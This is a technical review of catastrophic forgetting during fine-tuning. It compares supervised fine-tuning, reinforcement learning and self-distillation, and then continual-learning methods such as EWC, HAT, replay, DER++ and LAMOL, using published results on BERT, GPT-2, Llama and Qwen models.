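The clearest evidence that models with no spare capacity must forget comes from very small models. Marek and colleagues mostly trained models with at most 46 million weights, and they inferred capacity from size and pretraining loss instead of measuring how much information each model held.

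In their only experiment with a billion-weight model, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware design language, and tested it on science and general knowledge. Although its developers had trained it to answer users, the model still produced text resembling pretraining data when given only an opening marker, such as the start of a medical paper or a piece of program code. A KL penalty on these samples removed almost all the forgetting. The same penalty worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining data. But ordinary next-word training on that text caused more forgetting than using no protection, perhaps because the model also had to learn the unfamiliar text.

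The Llama model evidently had enough spare capacity to learn Verilog, but this doesn't show how much more it could have learned. Most of the experiments added only one new task, and a long sequence of datasets could use up capacity that a single dataset leaves free.

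## Supervised fine-tuning compared with other kinds of training

A KL penalty reduces forgetting by keeping a model's predictions close to its old ones. Some kinds of training may keep them close without a penalty, because they train the model on text it was already likely to generate. Several research groups have proposed that forgetting depends mainly on how much the training targets differ from what the model would generate. If they are right, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers written by someone else, should cause more forgetting than training on the model's own answers.

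### A clue from continued pretraining

Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, continued pretraining BERT and RoBERTa to fill in missing words, using scientific abstracts from two new fields in each of five stages. To measure forgetting, they then fine-tuned the models on tasks unrelated to science. On one of these, QNLI, RoBERTa scored 92.1%, compared with 92.7% without the extra pretraining, and BERT scored 90.0%, compared with 90.4%.

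When they instead trained RoBERTa to classify the abstracts by field, two fields at a time, it ended at 20% accuracy over all ten fields, compared with 80% for joint training. Comparing this result with the word-prediction test exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of training, because the classifier had to keep its old classes in a shared output layer, while the models in the word-prediction test got a new output layer and fresh training before each test.

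Their image experiments are a fairer comparison. The transformer BEiT had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and the transformer ViT had learned from labeled images. Each continued its original kind of training on nature photographs, and the researchers then fine-tuned both to recognize everyday objects. The extra training lowered BEiT's accuracy from 90.2% to 86.5% and ViT's from 90.6% to 77.4%. Training on labels therefore reduced accuracy more, although the researchers did not measure how far the labels were from the models' own predictions.

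### Reinforcement learning at the same new-task score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This is on-policy training, because the model learns from outputs it has just produced.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers.

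The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, and compared the best old-task scores at each level of new-task accuracy. For the language models, the old tasks were six tests of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. As new-task accuracy rose, old-task scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The decline was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains in new-task accuracy came with large drops in old-task scores. In chemistry and tool use, old-task scores fell steeply only as the models approached their highest new-task accuracy.

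### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence from the base model (the model before fine-tuning) to the fine-tuned one. It is averaged over questions from the new task, so a developer can compute it without any old data. Like the penalty that Marek and colleagues used, it weights each answer by its probability under the base model, so it is large when the fine-tuned model almost never gives answers that the base model often gave.

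Most of the evidence comes from an image network small enough to train to completion many times with each method. The network first learned to recognize digits and clothing, and was then fine-tuned only on digits. During fine-tuning, any digit label of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labeled 0 or 8, and the network could solve the task in many ways. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models.

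The opposite direction of the KL divergence explained 93% in the image network. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. This weakens a competing explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), which found that supervised fine-tuning changes weights far more than reinforcement learning in every layer and suggested that these larger updates overwrite what a model has learned.

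In the digit task, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the base network's own predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. How much a model forgets therefore depends on which correct answers it learns to give.

### Two ways to stop being wrong

Suppose a base model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one of two correct answers, A or B. One way to make it always correct is to remove the wrong answer and keep A and B in their old proportions. Another is to train it to copy a teacher who always answers B.

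| | Base model | Correct answers kept in proportion | Teacher copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer A | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| Answer B | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| KL divergence, new from base | 0 | −ln 0.4 = 0.92 | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 |

The last row uses the opposite direction of the KL divergence, weighting answers by the new model's probabilities. If $S$ is the set of correct answers, the divergence of any model that is always correct splits into two parts:

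$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = -\ln p_{\text{base}}(S) + \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid S)\big)$$

The first part, 0.92 here, is unavoidable for any model that is never wrong. The second measures how much the proportions among correct answers have changed. It is zero if they stay the same and 1.39 for the model that copies the teacher.

Both KL divergences would be infinite in the direction Shenfeld and colleagues measured, because the new models never give an answer that the base model gives 60% of the time. Real models give every answer some probability. If each new model gave a probability of 1% to every answer it had dropped, the divergences would be 2.09 and 3.25, so their order would not change.

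On-policy training tends toward the solution closer to what the model already does, because the model supplies the examples. Suppose A and B are both correct answers, and out of 100 attempts the model writes about 60 wrong answers, 30 A's and 10 B's. If training keeps only the correct ones, A still outnumbers B by three to one. If a teacher's dataset contains only B, training on it makes the model less likely to answer A, even though A is correct.

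Shenfeld and colleagues proved that repeated sampling and selection leads to the closest always-correct model under idealized assumptions, including that the model fits the selected answers exactly in each round. Ordinary gradient steps don't fit them exactly. If a model has a separate score for each answer, an average step raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability, so A gains faster than B. But even a model that ended up always answering A would have a divergence of only 1.20.

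A teacher's answers can also happen to be close to the model's own. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions used for supervised fine-tuning. A Gemma model trained on them forgot much more broadly than a smaller Qwen model did, probably because the two Qwen models already wrote alike. A teacher's answers can differ from the model's own in style, too. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple classifier that training on correct answers can still cause forgetting if the model also learns the arbitrary style in which they are written.

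### The reward or the model's own answers

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and it usually also trains against wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| Method | Who wrote the answers | Trains against wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
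| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | High |

GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question. 1–0 Reinforce trains only on the correct answers the model has just written. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so GRPO's use of wrong answers can't be what protects old abilities.

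In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with larger models. They trained models on instruction following, the knowledge test MMLU, or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, and measured the average drop in score on other tasks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. REINFORCE is simpler than GRPO and does not compare answers with each other. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the drop on the others, in points.

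| Model and new task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
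| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO but forgot little in most cases. The version of GRPO tested included a KL penalty, and removing it made little difference except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers did not prevent forgetting when the model wrote them all before training. Chen and colleagues had each starting model write five answers per question, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the model on them for two epochs. After training on MMLU this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0. When trained with GRPO instead, they lost 0.3 and 0.5 points. Generating a new set of answers at the start of every epoch removed most or all of the forgetting in the Qwen models tested.

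This is hard to explain with the KL account, because the starting model's correct answers are sampled from the solution with the lowest divergence. One likely reason is that the models fitted these particular answers too closely instead of learning the distribution they came from. They trained at a high learning rate, 0.0001, and their KL divergence from the base model ended up 7 to 10 times as large as with GRPO. Models are less likely to memorize particular answers when they train on new ones in every epoch.

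Training on a reward does not by itself prevent forgetting. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's weights and move toward the changes that earn a higher reward. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way got worse at an earlier task as training went on, while models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, remained stable. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to limit forgetting mainly because it trains the model on answers the model has just generated, using the reward to select among them.

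### Self-distillation

If the reward only selects answers, something else could replace it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used written demonstrations instead. Their method uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, is given the same question with a demonstration of a good response. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them.

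The student therefore learns from a demonstration without copying it. On a set of tool-use problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% unaided and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt. Its KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 with the demonstrations in its prompt and 1.26 after supervised fine-tuning on them. A model trained on three tasks in a row with ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill once training on the next task began, while a model trained with self-distillation kept all three. Self-distillation requires a model that can already make good use of an example in its prompt.

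*TMS* (2026) also gets much of the benefit without a reward, by matching the training answers to the model as it changes.

### Supervised fine-tuning with better settings

The strongest evidence against the claim is that careful supervised fine-tuning can do nearly as well. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated parts of these experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, where Chen and colleagues had seen a loss of 38.5 points. One supervised setting matched GRPO's MMLU score with essentially no loss elsewhere.

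They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation on Qwen2.5-7B. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the highest sum of new-task accuracy and average accuracy on nine kinds of ability the model already had.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
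| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam. The gap there becomes much wider if the developer allows a loss of at most three points on earlier abilities, with self-distillation gaining 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning 7.3. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Choosing the settings for supervised fine-tuning by new-task accuracy alone, as developers often do, raised the gain in chemistry by 2.2 points but increased the loss on earlier abilities by 7.1.

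Some earlier comparisons may therefore have overstated how much supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting. *RL's Razor* used no supervised learning rate below 0.00001 for its language models. That is twice the rate at which Lin and colleagues had found heavy forgetting in a Qwen model of the same size, though on different data. On-policy training seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it isn't the only way to avoid it.

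### Limits of the KL account

Later tests of whether KL divergence predicts forgetting have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two across their runs, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but among the supervised runs a larger divergence often came with less forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness fell steadily as divergence grew during fine-tuning on math problems. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though each correlation was calculated from only six models.

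In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for a better explanation inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads, which separately mix information between tokens. They replaced the activity of some heads with the same heads' activity on an altered question, for example one with a different molecule. They searched for a small set of heads, which they call a circuit, where this replacement made the model give the altered question's answer.

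The base model's circuit for chemistry questions included 297 of its 576 attention heads. About 52% of them were still in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, and 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning learned the chemistry task more slowly but kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the base model was larger. KL divergence alone therefore did not predict which model would forget more.

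The study covers one model and one task, and it does not compare the two methods from the same starting point. Reinforcement learning began from the supervised model, so its higher overlap suggests that it restored heads that supervised fine-tuning had removed from the circuit. The circuit was also for the new task, so it is indirect evidence about old abilities. The researchers measured KL divergence on questions from the old tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* measured it on the new task.

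That difference can matter a lot. In Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, models that handle both images and text learned five recent tasks in a row, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. The usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, did not prevent it and made the models learn less. Luo and colleagues argue that such a penalty protects old tasks only if they resemble the new one. They proved a limit based on the divergence on the old task itself:

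$$\text{change in old-task reward} \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ the average KL divergence per token from the old model to the new one. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 the limit is 100 points, which is already the largest possible loss.

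Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting within a single task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) followed individual problems during GRPO training on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Models became worse at some problems they had been able to solve, and part of this loss remained at the end of training. Replaying the model's earlier successful solutions helped it remain able to solve more problems when given up to 128 attempts at each.

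## Continual learning methods tested on BERT and similar models

Replaying a model's earlier solutions during reinforcement learning is a recent use of an older method from continual learning. Researchers in this field study how to train a network on a series of tasks without making it forget the earlier ones. They developed replay and its main alternatives largely on small networks for images and games, and began testing them on BERT and similar models around 2020. In most of these tests, training on old examples worked far better than limiting changes to weights, but the exact ranking of methods depends heavily on the test setup.

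### A penalty on moving important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) holds the weights that mattered for an old task in place and lets the others move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. If a model learns dataset A and then dataset B, the log-probability of a set of weights $\theta$ given both is

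$$\log p(\theta \mid A,B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B)$$

Here $\log p(B \mid \theta)$ is the ordinary loss on B with its sign reversed, and $\log p(B)$ does not depend on the weights. Everything that A contributes is in $\log p(\theta \mid A)$. Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates $p(\theta \mid A)$ with a bell curve centered on $\theta^*$, the weights the model had after learning A. Training on B then minimizes

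$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, which measures how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions on A. Its formula, as given in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim A}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(y \mid x,\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

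Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates the Fisher information by squaring the gradient of the log-probability for each example in a sample of old data, then averaging the results. In the image experiments of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate. Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher information approximates the curvature, so EWC most strongly resists changes to the weights that would raise that loss most steeply.

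In the earlier two-weight model, the old loss has curvature 100 for one weight and 1 for the other. We assume the new task pulls each weight by 1, and the new loss falls from 1 to 0 if both move that far.

| Penalty | First weight moves | Second weight moves | Rise in old loss | New loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Equal (100 on both weights) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
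| EWC (100 and 1) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

The equal penalty protects the old task but blocks nearly all new learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same thing in a small network trained to read handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. The network could not learn the second task properly with an equal penalty, but with EWC it learned that task without forgetting the first.

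They also trained a game-playing network on sets of ten Atari games. Without EWC, its total score stayed below 1, on a scale where 10 means at least human-level play in every game. With EWC, it learned several games. The network also replayed recent experience from each game and had a few weights specific to each game, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

### Separate units for each task

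Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, gave each task its own set of units (neurons). Their method, HAT, multiplies the output of unit $i$ during task $t$ by a gate

$$a_i^t = \sigma(s\,e_i^t)$$

where $e_i^t$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ squashes its input to between 0 and 1. At the start of each epoch $s$ is small, so every gate is about one half. The program then raises $s$ until the gates are nearly 0 or 1, which leaves the task with a definite set of active units.

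On later tasks, the program multiplies the gradient of the weight between units $i$ and $j$ by

$$1-\min(a_i,\,a_j)$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the highest gate values that any earlier task gave those units. If both are 1, the weight can't change. If one is 1 and the other 0.25, it changes at three quarters of the normal rate. An extra term in the loss penalizes a task for claiming units that no earlier task uses, which saves room for later ones.

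On sequences of eight image datasets, HAT cut forgetting by 45% to 80% compared with earlier methods. HAT needs each example's task label to choose its gates. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) avoids this requirement by combining HAT with a method that predicts the task from the example.

### Replaying stored examples

In experience replay, the program keeps a buffer of old examples and trains on some of them alongside each batch of new ones. A common way to fill a buffer of size $M$ is reservoir sampling. The program stores the first $M$ examples. After that, it stores the $n$th example with probability $M/n$, overwriting a random example in the buffer. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the method works even when the length of the stream is unknown.

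Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, also store the scores that the model gave each class when the example entered the buffer. Their method, DER++, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $z$ are the stored scores, $h_\theta(x)$ the model's current scores for the same example, and $\ell$ the ordinary loss on its label $y$. The averages run over examples drawn from the buffer.

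The scores carry more information than the label, which names only one class. For "My card never arrived", the scores also show that "lost card" was a plausible answer and "exchange rate" was not. DER++ keeps the labels as well as the scores because examples stored just after a sudden change of task may have scores that are still biased toward the old classes.

### Letting the model write its own old examples

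A text-generating model can do without a buffer by imitating its old training data. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, turned every task into question answering and trained the smallest GPT-2, an early GPT-type model from OpenAI, to do two things with each example. It learned to answer the question, and it learned to write out the whole example (context, question and answer) after a special marker. The loss is

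$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{write}}$$

Before each new task, the model writes imitations of old examples, and training then mixes them with the new data. The number of imitations is a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of the new dataset. With a single marker for all tasks, the oldest tasks soon disappear. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, the first task makes up about 1% of the data during the second task but only about 0.01% during the third. One remedy is a separate marker for each task. According to *Ask Question First for Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning* (2022), each earlier task then gets

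$$\frac{\gamma}{t-1}\,|D_t|$$

imitations, where $|D_t|$ is the size of the new dataset and $t$ its place in the sequence. If the third task has 6,920 examples and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the model writes 692 for each of the two earlier tasks.

Sun and colleagues tested this on three small datasets (movie reviews, questions about who did what in a sentence, and restaurant bookings) in all six possible orders. The scores are averages over the three tasks at the end of training.

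| Method | Worst order | Best order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 24.7 | 62.9 | 39.3 |
| EWC (online version) | 35.5 | 64.7 | 47.0 |
| LAMOL, 5% imitations | 73.4 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| LAMOL, 20% imitations | 78.7 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| 5% real old examples | 77.7 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| Joint training | – | – | 81.5 |

The online version of EWC keeps one running total of each parameter's importance instead of a separate record for each task. The LAMOL rows use separate markers.

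Real examples helped more than generated ones. A model trained on five tasks in sequence scored 74.5 with 5% real examples and 74.3 with 20% generated examples. Some generated examples belonged to the wrong task, such as a movie review produced after the marker for database queries, and long passages were harder to imitate well.

### Five models and three datasets

*Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning* (Wu, Caccia and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison of these methods on models of BERT's generation. It covers BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a small model that reuses its weights in every layer), GPT-2 and XLNet (which predicts words in varying orders). The models had 12 to 125 million weights, and each had a new classifier on top.

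The researchers split three datasets into tasks of ten classes each. CLINC150 contains requests to a digital assistant, with 100 examples in each of its 150 classes. MAVEN, for recognizing types of events, has 163 classes, and WebRED, for recognizing relations between things named in a sentence, has 243. Class sizes in MAVEN and WebRED vary widely, and some classes have as few as 15 examples. The table shows BERT's average accuracy, in percent, at the end of each sequence. "Class" means class-incremental and "task" means task-incremental.

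| Method | CLINC150, class | CLINC150, task | MAVEN, class | MAVEN, task | WebRED, class | WebRED, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 15.1 | 51.2 | 7.6 | 31.2 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| EWC | 12.1 | 41.7 | 6.9 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| HAT | – | 34.6 | – | 33.5 | – | 21.1 |
| Replay | 82.1 | 92.0 | 57.1 | 39.7 | 36.1 | 59.9 |
| DER++ | 86.3 | 94.7 | 50.4 | 66.4 | 29.4 | 47.5 |
| Joint training | 95.7 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 69.8 | 95.6 |

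Replay's task-incremental score on MAVEN, 39.7, is probably a misprint, because the same model can't score lower when it is told the task. If it picks the right class out of all 163, it must also pick it out of the ten in that task. The published table also lists the same figure, 39.74, for XLNet with HAT on MAVEN.

The other four models gave much the same picture. These are class-incremental scores averaged over the three datasets:

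| Method | ALBERT | BERT | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 5.2 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| EWC | 5.4 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Replay | 40.8 | 58.4 | 51.5 | 57.2 | 54.9 |
| DER++ | 43.1 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| Joint training | 79.7 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 88.0 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that BERT was still a good choice, but the method mattered far more than the model. HAT did about as well on average as sequential fine-tuning (27.8% versus 26.9% in the task-incremental setting) but took longer to train.

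They also report that HAT was the only method with positive forward transfer. This result is hard to interpret because the formula they print subtracts an untrained model's accuracy from the final accuracy. By that formula, replay would also have scored far above zero, so they must have calculated the figures differently.

Uneven class sizes made replay much less effective. BERT with replay reached 86% of the accuracy of joint training on CLINC150, but only 57% on MAVEN and 52% on WebRED. Longer task sequences may account for part of the gap, since WebRED has about 24 tasks and CLINC150 has 15. A randomly filled buffer also reproduces the imbalance. If it holds 200 of MAVEN's roughly 32,000 training examples, a class with ten examples has only about a 6% chance of appearing in the buffer at all.

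In the class-incremental setting, DER++ did better than plain replay on CLINC150 but worse on MAVEN and WebRED with all five models. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that constraining a model is less robust than replaying examples. Another possible explanation is that DER++ stored poor scores for rare classes because the model had barely learned those classes by then.

### Forgetting layer by layer

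To see which layers of BERT forgot, Wu and colleagues averaged the representations of each class at each of the 12 layers, then assigned every test example to the class with the nearest average. After sequential fine-tuning, accuracy had dropped in the middle layers as well as the last ones. But Zheng and colleagues reported that the top layer still separated the classes well at the end of the sequence, even though the classifier could no longer recognize the old classes.

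This test probably overstates the models' performance, because it compares the test examples with class averages calculated from those same examples. A class with 15 examples has three in the test set, so each makes up a third of the average it is compared with.

Replay reduced forgetting in BERT's middle and final layers, according to AI-Scholar's study summary, *Comparing Prior Learning Language Models In Continuous Learning*. In RoBERTa and GPT-2, it mainly helped the classifier, and in XLNet it also helped the top layer. ALBERT's inner layers were more fragile than BERT's, possibly because its layers share weights, so one update changes them all. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* also traced most forgetting in image networks to the layers nearest the output, and found that methods for reducing forgetting work by stabilizing those layers.

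### Why a penalty can be worse than nothing

EWC scored below sequential fine-tuning in 20 of the 30 comparisons by Wu and colleagues, but many of these differences mean little because both methods had lost nearly all the old classes. A model that recognized the last ten classes perfectly and no others would average 6.7% on CLINC150, about 6% on MAVEN and about 4% on WebRED. Most of the class-incremental scores for both methods are close to these figures.

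The class-incremental setting is particularly hard for EWC because its penalty doesn't train the model to distinguish old classes from new ones. Even if the old weights stay in place, the output vectors of the new classes can grow until those classes score highest on old texts. Replay puts examples of old and new classes in the same batch, so labeling an old text with a new class immediately increases the loss.

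That does not explain the task-incremental result on CLINC150, where EWC lowered BERT's accuracy from 51.2% to 41.7%. A likely reason is that the penalty interferes with new learning, and more so as tasks accumulate. In the two-weight example, the second weight moves halfway to its best value for the new task. If ten earlier tasks each hold it in place with the same force, it moves only an eleventh of the way. A model that learns each new task poorly can end up with lower average accuracy even if it forgets less.

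The measure of importance can also be wrong. Buzzega and colleagues note that EWC computes it at the weights the model had after an old task, so it may no longer be valid once the weights have moved. It is also unreliable for a model that fits its data very well. Suppose a two-class model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the score is then 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. Averaging the square over both possible answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities, instead gives 0.0099, which is 99 times as large. Developers use both calculations, and a penalty strength that suits one can be far too weak or too strong for the other. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) is about such choices.

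With $\lambda$ set to zero, EWC is the same as sequential fine-tuning. EWC with a well-chosen $\lambda$ should therefore never do much worse than sequential fine-tuning, and scoring almost ten points lower suggests that the chosen $\lambda$ did not suit the task. Sun and colleagues found that EWC beat sequential fine-tuning in all six task orders, by 7.7 points on average. Their GPT-2 generated its answers as text, so it had no separate classifier to forget, and it learned three tasks instead of 15.

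### How the test picks the winner

Buzzega and colleagues tested the same methods under several conditions, so their results show how the ranking changes. They used image networks that had not been pretrained. In the table, the photographs are from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes they split into five tasks. The digit experiments use 20 tasks, with the digits scrambled as in the EWC experiments.

| Test | Sequential | EWC (online) | Replay, 200 stored | Replay, 500 stored |
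|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, class-incremental | 19.6% | 19.5% | 44.8% | 57.7% |
| Photographs, task-incremental | 61.0% | 68.3% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| Scrambled digits | 40.7% | 75.8% | 72.4% | 80.6% |

EWC helps on the photographs only when the model is given the task identity. On the scrambled digits, it nearly doubles accuracy even without it, probably because every task has the same ten classes and the output layer never has to learn new ones. EWC's early reputation rested partly on the scrambled-digit test, and Serrà and colleagues note that others had already suspected that the test favored certain methods.

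The ranking of the methods also depends on the size of the buffer. On the scrambled digits, EWC did better than replay when replay stored 200 examples and worse when it stored 500. iCaRL stores an equal number of examples for each class and assigns an image to the class with the nearest average. On the class-incremental photographs, it scored 49.0% to replay's 44.8% with 200 stored examples, but 47.6% to replay's 57.7% with 500. Comparisons between EWC and replay are also uneven because EWC stores no old examples. EWC may therefore be the only option for a developer who has to delete old data for legal reasons.

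Sun and colleagues' results show that the order of tasks can determine whether a method does better or worse than sequential fine-tuning, so testing only one order can mislead. They tested memory aware synapses, a relative of EWC that estimates each weight's importance from its effect on the model's outputs. When the model learned the movie reviews, then the questions about sentences, then the bookings, this method scored 36.5 and sequential fine-tuning scored 50.2. When the bookings came before the questions, the method scored 45.3 and sequential fine-tuning 24.7.

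Tuning can account for much of a new method's lead. The method by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, which combines sparse replay with brief retraining at test time, averaged 70.7% on the five-dataset stream in its original publication, compared with 76.5% for LAMOL. When Sun and colleagues reimplemented the older method with different settings, it reached 74.2%, reducing LAMOL's lead from 5.8 points to 2.3.

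A higher final average after the whole sequence can also come partly from learning the tasks better in the first place, rather than from forgetting less. GPT-2 fine-tuned on Yelp reviews alone scored 67.7%, while the BERT model in the earlier study scored 50.7%. On DBPedia the figures were 99.1% and 30.5%. Buzzega and colleagues trained for 50 to 100 epochs per task on their harder image datasets so that they could separate forgetting from a failure to learn. They suspect that some methods outperformed replay in earlier studies only because those studies used about 1,000 examples per task, which favors fast learning.

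Accuracy tables rarely include training time, although it can rule a method out. MER, an elaborate version of replay, took about 300 hours to train on the photographs, compared with 2.5 hours for DER, the version of DER++ without the labels, so Buzzega and colleagues left MER out of their main comparison.

Some datasets, such as CLINC150, are poor tests of what a model has retained. Zheng and colleagues' linear probes already scored about 91% on CLINC150 before any training on the tasks, and LAMOL barely changed that. On FewRel, which is harder, the probe ended at 81.5% with LAMOL and 77.4% with sequential fine-tuning, so LAMOL did improve the representations a little.

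The ranking can reverse if the developer adapts the model again before testing it. *Improving Representational Continuity with Supervised Continued Pretraining* (2023) gave the final model a small amount of labeled data from each old task before measuring its accuracy. DER and some other methods designed to prevent forgetting could then do worse than plain sequential training. A developer who keeps a few labeled examples from old tasks may care more about this result than about accuracy without adaptation.

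### What later work confirmed and overturned

The advantage of replay has held up. When Luo and colleagues trained BERT on a sequence of tasks with replay, its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 83.6% to 81.1%. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, imitated examples still beat sequential fine-tuning but fell far short of the ideal. On CLINC150, which has 15 tasks and many similar classes, LAMOL ended at 35% to 43%, depending on the version, while the probes reached 91%. Sun and colleagues had seen near-perfect retention, but with sequences of only three and five tasks.

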